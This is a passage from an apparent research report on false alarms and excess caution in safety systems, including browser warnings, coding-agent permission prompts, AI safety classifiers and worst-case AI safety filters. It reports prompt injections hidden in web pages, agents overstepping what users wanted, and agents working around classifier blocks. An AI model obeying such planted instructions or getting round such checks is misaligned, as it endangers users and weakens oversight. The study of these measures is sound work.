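Common faults can look like attacks on connections, which are rare. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Where the Wild Warnings Are* that Chrome users saw hundreds of millions of certificate warnings a month when there was no attack. They collected 361 million error reports from volunteers over a year and wrote rules that identified a cause for 63 per cent of them.

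On Windows, a third of the reports of certificate errors came from computers with the wrong date or time. Certificates are valid only between two dates, so a computer whose clock is slow may reject a new one as not yet valid. On Android, 36 per cent came from websites that did not send the extra certificates linking their own to an authority the browser trusts. Hotel and airport networks caused other errors by intercepting connections to show a login page. Governments ran 65 of the 100 websites with the most reports of server errors, and Acer and colleagues worry that this teaches people to click through warnings on important sites, such as those for paying tax.

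Error reports can be used to find false alarms that a browser could remove, but not to count how many warnings were true, because an attacker can block the reports. When Chrome recognises a network's login page, for example, it can ask the user to log in instead of warning of an attack. Acer and colleagues expected four changes to Chrome to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings. If the browser diagnoses these cases correctly, the remaining warnings are more often true and users lose no protection.

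### Redesigning the warning

Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users, but false alarms do not explain the gap. Part of it arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Somebody who left one faulty site and visited a second faulty site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50 per cent in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome. Chrome also did not let users override warnings on some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been most cautious. Akhawe and Felt calculate that this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

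Design accounted for much of the rest of the gap. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues report in *Improving SSL Warnings* that the look of the warnings explained between a third and a half of the gap in an earlier experiment. They then tested a new Chrome warning with simpler text, a bright blue button for leaving the site, and the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced".

| Version of Chrome's certificate warning | Users who heeded it |
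|---|---|
| Old text, old design | 30.9% |
| New text, old design | 32.1% |
| New text, new design, yellow background | 53.3% |
| New text, new design, grey background | 58.3% |

After Google released the grey version, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37 to 62 per cent. It was still 61 per cent some months later, so novelty was probably not the main reason for the rise.

More users heeded the new warning, but not because they understood it better. When Felt and colleagues asked people what might happen if they ignored it while checking their email, 49 per cent chose the right answer out of two, no better than guessing. The design steers people away from safe sites as well as dangerous ones, and because most certificate warnings are false, most of the additional compliance probably prevented no attacks. Felt and colleagues could not measure whether people heeded true warnings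 more often than false ones. They also could not count users who bypassed the warning by opening the site in another browser, which Chrome did not record.

### Repeated warnings

In laboratory studies of alarms, researchers have had trouble distinguishing habituation from a reasonable judgement that most alarms are false. Experiments on software warnings make this easier because researchers can change a warning's appearance without changing its meaning.

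Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, showed 40 warnings to 15 people in a brain scanner, four times a day for five days, while a camera tracked their eyes. Half the warnings always looked the same. The others varied, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Activity in visual areas of the brain fell as warnings were repeated, and people's eyes paused on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week. Attention fell more slowly for the varied warnings, as it had in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, which used a single scanning session with 25 people.

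Looking less closely at a familiar picture may be sensible, so Vance and colleagues also measured behavior. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card. The students saw about five lists each weekday, and more than a third included a risky permission.

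| Risky apps rejected | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looks the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning changes its look | 87% | 76% |

The 21-point difference is good evidence that habituation itself matters. The apps were safe, so the students may have learned that ignoring a warning did no harm, but both groups could learn that equally well, and a warning's appearance doesn't indicate whether it is true. Varying the appearance slowed the decline without stopping it, and the study was too short to show whether people would eventually get used to the variations too.

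A security warning can lose its effect without ever giving a false alarm, because people habituated to harmless messages from other programs can carry that habituation over to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures online and showed them one security warning, either at the start or after 14 routine notifications. People who had dismissed the notifications paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less often, especially if it looked like the notifications. To test whether tiredness explained this, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning, and concluded that it did not. A later work with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), found the same carry-over in field experiments. It also found that warnings resist the effect better if they look different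 from notifications or require a different action.

### Coding agents that ask permission

AI coding agents write software and run commands on a programmer's computer, where a mistake can delete files or publish private data. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user to approve every command and file edit by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative" and acknowledges that some developers turn the checks off.

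Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. About half of active command-line users had written rules approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is close to approving everything. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, said that tiredness with prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

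Users who do get prompts approve 97 per cent of them, up from the 93 per cent that Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone does not show that. Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. If one command in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands, and someone who never read them would approve 100 per cent. Real users would be rejecting more commands than the perfect reviewer, yet they might still approve every harmful one.

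Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they evidently do not approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives a programmer much more to disagree with than a single command, so the difference in rejection rates is only weak evidence that people read prompts carelessly.

To find out whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. It replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

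The fall is consistent with habituation, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the beginning. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work. They also had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because none of their own code was at risk in the test environment. The browser studies suggest that people are more willing to click through warnings in such settings, so the 13.6 per cent probably understates the share of dangerous commands that users catch on their own projects.

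### Classifiers and sandboxes

Anthropic's replacement for most of the prompts is auto mode, which uses an AI model as a classifier to decide whether actions may go ahead. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that some low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the classifier, while the rest go through a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous.

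Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms but misses more dangers. It also separates harmful from harmless actions better, with d' rising from about 2.9 to 3.6 on the real cases, so it does more than raise the threshold. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

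Most of the blocks may still be false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, about one block in six is correct, compared with one in 90 for the fast filter alone. But a block now goes back to the agent rather than to the user, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. The user has to step in only if the agent cannot proceed, for instance after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually takes some computing time but doesn't try the user's patience.

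The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands that Anthropic showed its testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed six that testers caught. Among sessions from real use that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action.

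OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar automatic reviewer. Tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used instructions hidden in web pages and other material to try to make the agents do harm. These attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time against Codex without the reviewer and 6 per cent with it. None of the 720 attacks on Anthropic's latest models in auto mode succeeded. Under 0.1 per cent succeeded with the checks off, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models, not the classifier.

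A sandbox avoids most of these judgements. It limits which files a command can change and which network addresses it can reach, so the agent can work inside it without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. The limits hold whether or not anyone is paying attention, although Anthropic says that some of its most surprising security failures have involved this kind of containment. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring, and tasks that need wider access to the network or the computer cannot run inside one. A programmer who keeps running into those limits has a reason to switch the sandbox off, just as one tired of prompts has a reason to skip them.

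## What the cases show about excess caution and safety

A programmer who skips permission prompts and a regulator that inhibits an altitude warning both give up protection to stop unwanted alarms. The table below compares the main cases and groups false and nuisance alarms together as unwanted, because many of the sources do not separate them.

| Case | Who weakened or ignored it | Unwanted share | How protection was lost | Evidence of harm | Remedy tried or proposed |
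|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude warning, Guam | Regulator | Unknown | Inhibited almost everywhere | Alert would have sounded; may not have saved the flight | NTSB recommendations |
| Hospital monitors | Nurses and other staff | 87 to 99% in Philadelphia | Late response, silencing, low volume | Reported deaths; studies of delay conflict | Individual settings, short delays |
| Terrain warning, Nepal | Crew | Unknown | Inhibited all flight | Strong; motive inferred | Reporting of nuisance alerts, spot checks |
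| Collision advisories | Pilots | About three-quarters in the US | Weak or no response | Weak; cause unknown | ACAS X |
| Low-altitude limit, Washington | TCAS designers | Unknown | No instruction near the ground | Strong in simulation | Lower limit under study |
| General alarm, Deepwater Horizon | Rig managers | Unknown | No automatic general alarm | Disputed | Two-minute delay, as on another rig |
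| Reservoir shutdown, Taum Sauk | Plant staff | Unknown | Long delay, stricter voting | Higher water; overflow likely anyway | Ten-second delay |
| Machine guards | Workers | Apparently small | Switch removed or fooled | Plausible; poorly counted | Safe modes for setting up |
| Lane warnings | Drivers | Unknown | Off in half of vehicles in 2016 | Probably small | Vibration, steering |
| Uber's test car | Engineers | Unpublished | Hard braking withheld | Strong for impact speed | Suppression removed |
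| Certificate warnings | Web users | Most | Clicked through | Unmeasured | Redesign, fewer false warnings |
| Coding agents' prompts | Programmers | Probably most | Skipped or approved unread | Most planted dangers approved | Classifier, sandbox |

The accidents with the best evidence of lost protection have no count of false alarms, and the evidence of harm is weaker for systems that do have good counts. The nearest figure for the Guam accident is from US en route centres, where Friedman-Berg and colleagues estimated that 91 per cent of minimum safe altitude warnings were nuisances.

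### How good is the causal evidence?

To show that excess caution made people less safe, an investigator has to establish that false alarms led someone to ignore or bypass the system and that the system would otherwise have prevented harm. No single kind of evidence is well suited to establishing both.

Accidents with a documented bypass best show what the system would have done. Investigators could rerun the flights at Guam and in Nepal with the warnings on, and estimate from the Uber car's data how fast it would have been going if it had braked. The evidence about motive varies more from case to case. Uber said it suppressed braking because of false alarms, but the Nepalese commission had to infer why the crew used the inhibit switch. At Taum Sauk, investigators found no record of why staff changed the voting logic that mattered that night.

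Studies disagree about whether false alarms are correlated with worse outcomes. Tornadoes killed more people where more warnings had been false. One study of nurses linked needless alarms to slower responses, but a larger study at the same hospital did not. Wickens and colleagues found no link among air traffic controllers. Any of these comparisons could hide a real effect or show a false one, because places and patients with many alarms differ in other ways.

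Experiments give the best evidence that false alarms change behaviour, because researchers can vary the false alarms and hold the rest of the task constant. But participants usually could not switch the alarm off, and they faced danger far more often than most operators do.

Comparisons of a system before and after a redesign are the most direct guide to what a designer should do, but redesigns tend to change several things at once. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, many more users heeded it, although the warnings were no more accurate than before. A rise in compliance after a redesign therefore doesn't prove that false alarms had been the problem.

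It is well established that false alarms can make operators less likely to respond to alarms, and there is good evidence that some bypasses removed important protection. Nobody knows how many accidents this causes.

### A simple model of protection

A system protects people from a danger if it detects the danger and somebody acts on the alarm. The share of dangers that meet both conditions is

protection = H × r

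where H is the hit rate and r is the chance that the operator responds to an alarm. For a system that acts by itself, r is the chance that it is switched on and free to act.

Suppose a detector has a d' of about 3.17 and danger is present on 1 occasion in 100. A cautious setting catches 99 per cent of dangers but gives an alarm on 20 per cent of safe occasions, so only about 5 per cent of its alarms are true. A less cautious setting catches 80 per cent of dangers and gives an alarm on 1 per cent of safe occasions, so about 45 per cent of its alarms are true.

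| How operators respond | Protection, cautious setting | Protection, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| They answer a share of alarms equal to the PPV | 5% | 36% |
| They answer 90% of alarms at either setting | 89% | 72% |

Either setting can perform much better than the other with the same detector. Disputes about whether a system is too cautious are therefore largely about the response curve, which is how r changes as the PPV falls.

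The cautious setting does worse than the stricter one only if operators respond to its alarms less than 81 per cent as often (0.80 divided by 0.99). If r fell from 90 to 75 per cent, the cautious setting would still do slightly better. For an automatic shutdown, staff would have to bypass the cautious version for about 70 days a year before a stricter version that they always left on protected the plant better.

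More protection may still not justify the extra needless responses. If operators answer 90 per cent of alarms, then with the cautious setting they deal with about 17 more dangers in 10,000 occasions but respond needlessly about 1,700 more times, or about 100 times for each extra danger. An airline might accept 100 needless climbs to avoid one collision with a mountain, but a plant manager would probably not accept 100 needless shutdowns to prevent a minor leak.

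The model leaves out late responses and anything the operator notices without the alarm. It also treats all alarms at a given setting alike, although an operator may be more likely to answer one that looks serious.

### Setting an alarm together with its operator

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, made the general case for choosing an alarm's threshold with the operator in mind. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two detectors that receive noisy and partly overlapping evidence. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the alarm by itself the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and operator together, and that accounting for the operator's workload could improve performance a great deal.

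In the simple model, if operators respond to alarms at a rate r equal to the PPV, the best threshold for the detector above is stricter than either setting in the table. At that threshold, the detector catches only 62 per cent of dangers, but three-quarters of its alarms are true, and operators act on about 46 per cent of all dangers.

Later work supports the principle. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Adjusting Alerting Thresholds*, give the example of a smoke alarm tuned to detect the faintest smoke. If its false alarms lead people to ignore it, the overall risk may rise. *On Optimizing Human-Machine Task Assignments* (2015) found a similar result for software that detects objects in images. The best threshold for the software alone was no longer the best once people had time to correct its output, and the best threshold changed with how much time they had.

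Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best performance a person and an alarm can reach together when they judge separate evidence. If each has a sensitivity (d') of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. If the alarm's d' is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair can reach only about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. When people distrust an alarm that is much better than they are, the pair does worse than the alarm would alone, and people who trust a poor alarm too much can do worse than they would without it. These results support automatic action where the alarm is clearly the better judge, and keeping a person involved where the two are about equally good.

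### What the response curve looks like

When people can't check whether an alarm is true, their response rate rises steeply with the share of alarms that are true. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants eventually answered about 16 per cent of alarms when one in ten was true, and almost all of them when at least seven in ten were true. Individual responses varied widely. Of the 35 participants who worked with alarms that were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, another 16 answered some of them, and three answered nearly all. A low average response rate may therefore mean that some operators provide no protection while others provide a good deal.

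The curve is much flatter when checking is easy. In the second experiment, a check took about eight seconds, and participants made the right decision on 98 per cent of alarms even when only one in ten was true. When participants had an extra task, however, they again ignored most of the alarms at the lowest PPV.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, came close to testing the model directly. They compared a cautious alarm with a stricter one in a simulated chemical plant where participants could not check the alarms. About 43 per cent of the cautious alarm's warnings were true, compared with 69 per cent of the stricter alarm's. Participants missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm, although it detected fewer faults than the cautious one.

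The response rates explain this result. In a similar experiment, reported in Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, the cautious version detected about 29 of every 30 faults. Students answered only 38 of its 68 alarms, so they would have dealt with about 16 of those faults. The stricter version detected only about 23 of 30, but people answered essentially every alarm, so they dealt with about 23.

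In Wickens and Colcombe's study of student pilots, by contrast, lowering the alert threshold made the pilots themselves better at telling conflicts from harmless encounters. Their d' rose from 1.89 to 3.38, although the alerts were about equally sensitive at both thresholds. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement. One possibility they raise is that pilots responded more slowly and so had more time to see how each encounter developed.

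The two results are more compatible than they look. The pilots' cautious alert and the plant's stricter alarm were both right about 70 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough that people still mostly respond. The plant's cautious alarm was right less than half the time. Wickens and Colcombe warn against assuming that the benefit they found would hold where far fewer alerts are true, as with hospital monitors and certificate warnings.

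### Other reasons for ignoring or bypassing alarms

High workload can look like distrust of alarms, as may have happened with the nurses in Philadelphia and the controller in Washington. But needless alarms also create work, so removing them should help whether the cause is workload or distrust.

How easy a system is to switch off affects how often annoyed people do so, but it doesn't cause their annoyance. Drivers were somewhat more likely to leave lane systems on if switching them off meant going through a menu. Yet hardly any Mazda owners switched theirs off, even though they could do it with a button.

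Pressure for output explains the defeated machine guards better than false alarms do, and it also contributed at Taum Sauk. More accurate sensors would not have reduced that pressure.

People's own view of the danger also matters, though it may change how they respond to false alarms rather than be a separate explanation for their behavior. Wiczorek and Meyer found that describing a task as cancer screening increased checking only among people whose system was prone to false alarms. Operators who think the danger is slight may therefore be most affected by false alarms.

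False alarms alone can make people ignore an alarm they can't check, but when people disable equipment, false alarms are more often one of several reasons.

### Why some systems keep their users' response

British airline crews reacted well to all 12 genuine terrain warnings in a year when most warnings were unwanted, so the share of unwanted alarms cannot be the only thing that affects how operators respond. Terrain warnings are rare, obeying them has little downside, and ignoring them is dangerous.

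Air traffic controllers can check a conflict alert at a glance, which may be why Wickens and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect among them.

Even easy checks become impractical when there are too many alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of how analysts handle cyberattack warnings, reports that in one large operation about 1 alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. It also defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which no analyst reaches a decision. By tracking this rate, security teams could roughly measure r without waiting for an attack to succeed.

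Designers can also limit the number of false alarms from the start, but the limit has to be in units that matter to the operator. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that listens for hazards hidden from a car's cameras. Its designers set the threshold to catch as many hazards as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate. A seemingly strict limit of 1 per cent of time windows produced 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, nearly five times the maximum manageable rate for an operator under the industrial standard ISA 18.2. The estimate of 58 is imprecise because the researchers had only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

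Where operators cannot check an alarm and most alarms are false, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond every time, as airlines require of pilots for the collision-avoidance system TCAS. If operators obey, this raises the response rate (r) without raising the alarm threshold, so the system does not miss more dangers. But European pilots followed only about 55 per cent of the TCAS advisories that researchers could assess, even on the more lenient measure.

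### What each remedy costs in missed dangers

Better sensing or processing can reduce false alarms and misses together. The terrain map did this for ground proximity warnings, and ACAS X did it in simulation using the same transponder data as TCAS. Such improvements take money and development time.

Graded alarms, also called likelihood alarms, keep the low threshold but show how strong the evidence is. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, a three-level version gave 16 red alarms, 88 per cent of them true, and 52 yellow warnings, 29 per cent of them true. Students answered every red alarm but only 12 of the yellow warnings. A four-level version added an amber warning that was true half the time. Students answered 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 remaining yellow ones.

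Both graded versions reduced needless responses, but neither significantly reduced missed faults. The response rates suggest that students would have dealt with about 18 of 30 faults with three levels and 20 with four, compared with 16 with the cautious alarm and 23 with the stricter one. The students in effect raised the threshold themselves by ignoring the weakest warnings. Someone with time to check could still use those warnings, which a stricter alarm would not give. Among pilots, however, Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from a third alert level, and Colcombe found that graded alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a low threshold.

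Delaying an alarm keeps it from sounding for conditions that correct themselves, but the harm a delay can do depends on how fast the danger develops. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that many air traffic alerts were very brief, so even a short delay might remove many of them. A ten-second delay would have made almost no difference at Taum Sauk, but losing 30 seconds is serious for a patient in cardiac arrest.

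Delaying automatic action reduces safety only slightly if the machine can still prevent the accident after a person would normally have acted. The US Air Force's ground collision system usually can, but a car at highway speed often has to brake before a driver normally would.

Making a system harder to switch off does not cause it to miss more dangers, and directly raises r for automatic systems. It helps less with warnings, because people can still ignore them. The false alarms also continue, and someone who badly wants to stop them may find a cruder method, such as pulling a circuit breaker.

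Users are poorly placed to choose their own alarm threshold, though letting them do so seems a natural compromise. *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* argues that people react strongly to false alarms and have trouble gathering the information they need to find the best setting. An operator hears every false alarm but may never learn of a danger that a less sensitive setting would have missed, so operators are likely to choose settings that produce fewer alarms.

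A temporary bypass removes protection for only a limited time if it ends automatically or somebody checks that it has ended. European cars turn automatic braking back on at every start, so a driver who switches it off loses it for only one trip. In a plant, engineers can also use a log of bypasses to see which protections people keep switching off. A similar log might have helped engineers in Nepal find the fault in the terrain warning unit, which no pilot had reported.

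## Deploying AI systems held to worst-case safety proofs

Some researchers want to let powerful AI systems carry out only those actions that a separate program, or filter, can show to be safe enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing alone cannot give high confidence in such systems, because testers may miss a serious fault, and calls for mathematical guarantees instead. The filters in these designs assess each action by the worst outcome their uncertainty allows, so they will block some harmless actions. People who need those actions done will then have a reason to bypass the filter.

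### How a worst-case filter decides

The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action. A safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable. A verifier uses the world model to prove that the action meets the specification or to put an upper limit on the probability of harm. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI screens DNA sequences before anyone makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification requires the AI to reject sequences that could help make a pathogen or a poison. For each sequence, the AI has to verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit.

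Nobody knows exactly which world model is right, so a cautious filter uses a set M of plausible ones. It allows an action a only if

maximum over m in M of P(harm | a, m) ≤ e

where e is the highest acceptable probability of harm. If the true model is somewhere in M, the true probability cannot exceed the maximum, so every allowed action meets the limit. The filter does not have to identify the true model.

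Adding a model to M can raise the maximum or leave it alone, but never lower it. A wider M therefore blocks the same actions as before and possibly more. Suppose that four models make different predictions about one action:

| Model | Probability that it is right | Harm it predicts | Maximum if M stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| C | 8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
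| D | 2% | 20% | 20% |

With a limit of 1 per cent, the filter allows the action if M contains only A, B and C, but blocks it if M also contains D. A filter that used the weighted average of all four predictions, 0.56 per cent, would allow it. The block is probably unnecessary, but if D is right, the averaging filter would allow an action with a one-in-five chance of harm.

The limit e also has to be far below 1 per cent for an AI that acts often. If an AI took 1,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing harm on any given day. To keep the chance of harm below 1 per cent a year, e would have to be about 1 in 36 million. A single model in M that predicts a greater risk than that is enough to block an action.

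M is likely to be wide wherever people are involved. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and understandably. They suggest that the world model could instead list possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier could check the specification against every one. An action would then have to be safe even if people reacted in the most harmful way on the list.

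### One right block in 500

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 actions a day, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the filter blocks 5 per cent. Over ten days, the AI proposes about one harmful action and the filter blocks 500 actions. Even if the filter catches every harmful action, only about one block in 500 is correct. To catch every harmful action and be correct in half of its blocks, the filter could block only 1 action in 5,000.

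A person who took two minutes to review each block would spend 100 minutes a day reviewing and see one that mattered every ten days, on average. The laboratory studies of alarm response provide little evidence about such a job, because even their least reliable alarms were true about a tenth of the time.

### A guardrail built on plausible theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to choose M. They imagine a committee of wise members, one of whom is right, whose theories all fit the data equally well. A majority vote may overrule the member who is right, but a committee that always acts on its highest estimate of risk never underestimates the danger.

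Real theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail ranks them by their probability given the data. A theory enters M if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In the example above, model D enters M only if α is 0.02 or lower. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the probability the true theory had before any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, M will always contain the true theory.

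The test of the guardrail used a simulated agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions with uncertain rewards. If a reward exceeded a threshold, an explosion ended the episode. The agent began with 1,024 equally probable theories about the rewards, so a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to one, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than a guardrail that averaged over the theories. The theorem covers the settings near zero, where the agent could hardly act. The test probably exaggerates how much reward an agent loses by being cautious, because high rewards caused the explosions, and an agent had to give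 up those rewards to avoid them.

Bengio and colleagues list overcautiousness first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, so more data may not shrink M enough. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

### Shields and backup controllers

Bengio and colleagues compare their guardrail to probabilistic shielding, an older technique that blocks actions too likely to cause harm according to a known model. Their bounds do not require knowing the true model, so the guardrail must consider a set of theories and may block more actions.

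Runtime assurance reduces how much engineers have to prove. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the machine while a monitor checks whether a simple, verified controller could still bring it to safety. If the next action would make that impossible, the simple controller takes over. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the simple controller, but not the complex one. Dalrymple and colleagues want such a backup because stopping an AI is not always safe. Disabling the controller of a moving car, for example, could itself cause an accident.

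How cautious such a system is depends on what the backup can do. If the backup can only brake, the monitor must reject any action after which braking would come too late, even if steering would have been enough. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most safety filters switch abruptly between leaving an action alone and overriding it, and proposes combining the two controllers more smoothly.

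### How often filters interfere

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how often a safety filter blocked safe actions and how much this hurt performance in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A planner steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with an extra obstacle somewhere in the way. The filter checked each planned series of pushes and braked the ball instead if it classified them as unsafe. The researchers used held-out examples to set the filter's threshold so that the probability of accepting a hazardous action would be at most 2 per cent. The filter did not take a maximum over models.

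The comparison covered three filters, which differed in how a neural network summarised the camera images for them. The goal figures cover only runs in which the ball could reach its goal.

| Source of the filter's information | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 72% | 48% |
| The planner's own network | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| The planner's network, also trained on safety | 32% | 32% | 1% |
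| A separate network trained only on safety | 19% | 72% | 7% |

The first two filters nearly eliminated collisions, partly because they stopped the ball before it made any real progress in more than 60 per cent of runs. The third let the planner reach as many goals as it did with no filter, with about a seventh of the collisions.

A filter can refuse more safe actions and still accept more hazards. The planner's network had discarded the block's position, so the filter that relied on that network accepted 15 per cent of the hazards the block caused. The filter with a separate network accepted 3 per cent when both filters had the same kind of classifier, and it refused about half as many safe actions.

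Mootz and colleagues also tested different permitted miss rates for a filter that was given the exact position of everything in the maze. It refused 5 per cent of safe actions when it was allowed to miss 20 per cent of hazards, 26 per cent when allowed to miss 2 per cent, and 60 per cent when allowed to miss 0.2 per cent. About 17 per cent of the recorded actions were hazardous. If only 1 in 10,000 had been, then even with a filter that refused 16 per cent of safe actions, only about 1 in 1,600 refusals would have been of hazardous actions.

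Other recent studies report how often a filter intervenes, a figure that includes necessary interventions as well as needless ones. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter that changed a human operator's commands to a robot in 8 per cent of control cycles with one arrangement of switches and 27 per cent with another. But the operator deliberately steered towards the wrong switch in every attempt, so many of those interventions were correct. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026), a filter was active 67 to 100 per cent of the time when the automation assisting a pilot was faulty. Without the filter, the faults made tracking errors 8 to 77 per cent larger than when the pilot flew alone, while with it the errors stayed within 14 per cent of that baseline.

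Some filters interfere less without giving up safety. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) presents one that estimates how much intervention each choice will require later. Across 100 simulated collision-avoidance cases, it needed about half as much intervention as a conventional filter while meeting the same safety conditions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares a general filter trained on several safety constraints with a specialised one trained on a single constraint. On a grasping task, the general filter had an intervention rate of 9 per cent, against 18 per cent for the specialised one, with a similar collision rate. On a wiping task, however, the general filter had a collision rate of 48 per cent, against 18 per cent for the specialised one.

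A filter can also come with a guarantee against excess caution. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) simulates N possible plans that could follow the proposed action, and intervenes only if none of them is safe. If

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1)

then an intervention means, with a probability of at least 1 − β, that no more than a share ε of the plans it could have drawn were safe. For ε of 1 per cent and β of 0.1 per cent, it needs about 1,580 plans. The guarantee is only as good as the method of drawing them, because a safe plan that the method seldom generates hardly counts.

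### What the proofs about ACAS X covered

ACAS X, the successor to the airliner collision avoidance system TCAS, is a useful precedent because researchers compared a proof with a real system whose designers had also penalized alerts. In 2015 Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out, for each type of advisory, a safe region of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near-collision (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). They checked the proofs with theorem-proving software.

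The proofs assume that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above and that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed. They also assume that the pilot begins to comply within a set time, such as five seconds for an ordinary climb advisory, and accelerates at the system's assumed rate or harder. Within those limits, the proofs cover every possible response, including climbing faster than the advisory requires.

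Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with a 2014 version of the table from which ACAS X selects its advisories. They used the simplest regions, which assume an immediate response, and examined 4,461,600 head-on situations in which the system had not yet given an advisory. In 44,306 of these, about 1 per cent, the table's choice did not meet the conditions for safety. (The paper reports 1.2 per cent, but its counts give 1.0.) In 11,524 of those cases, the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to work. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

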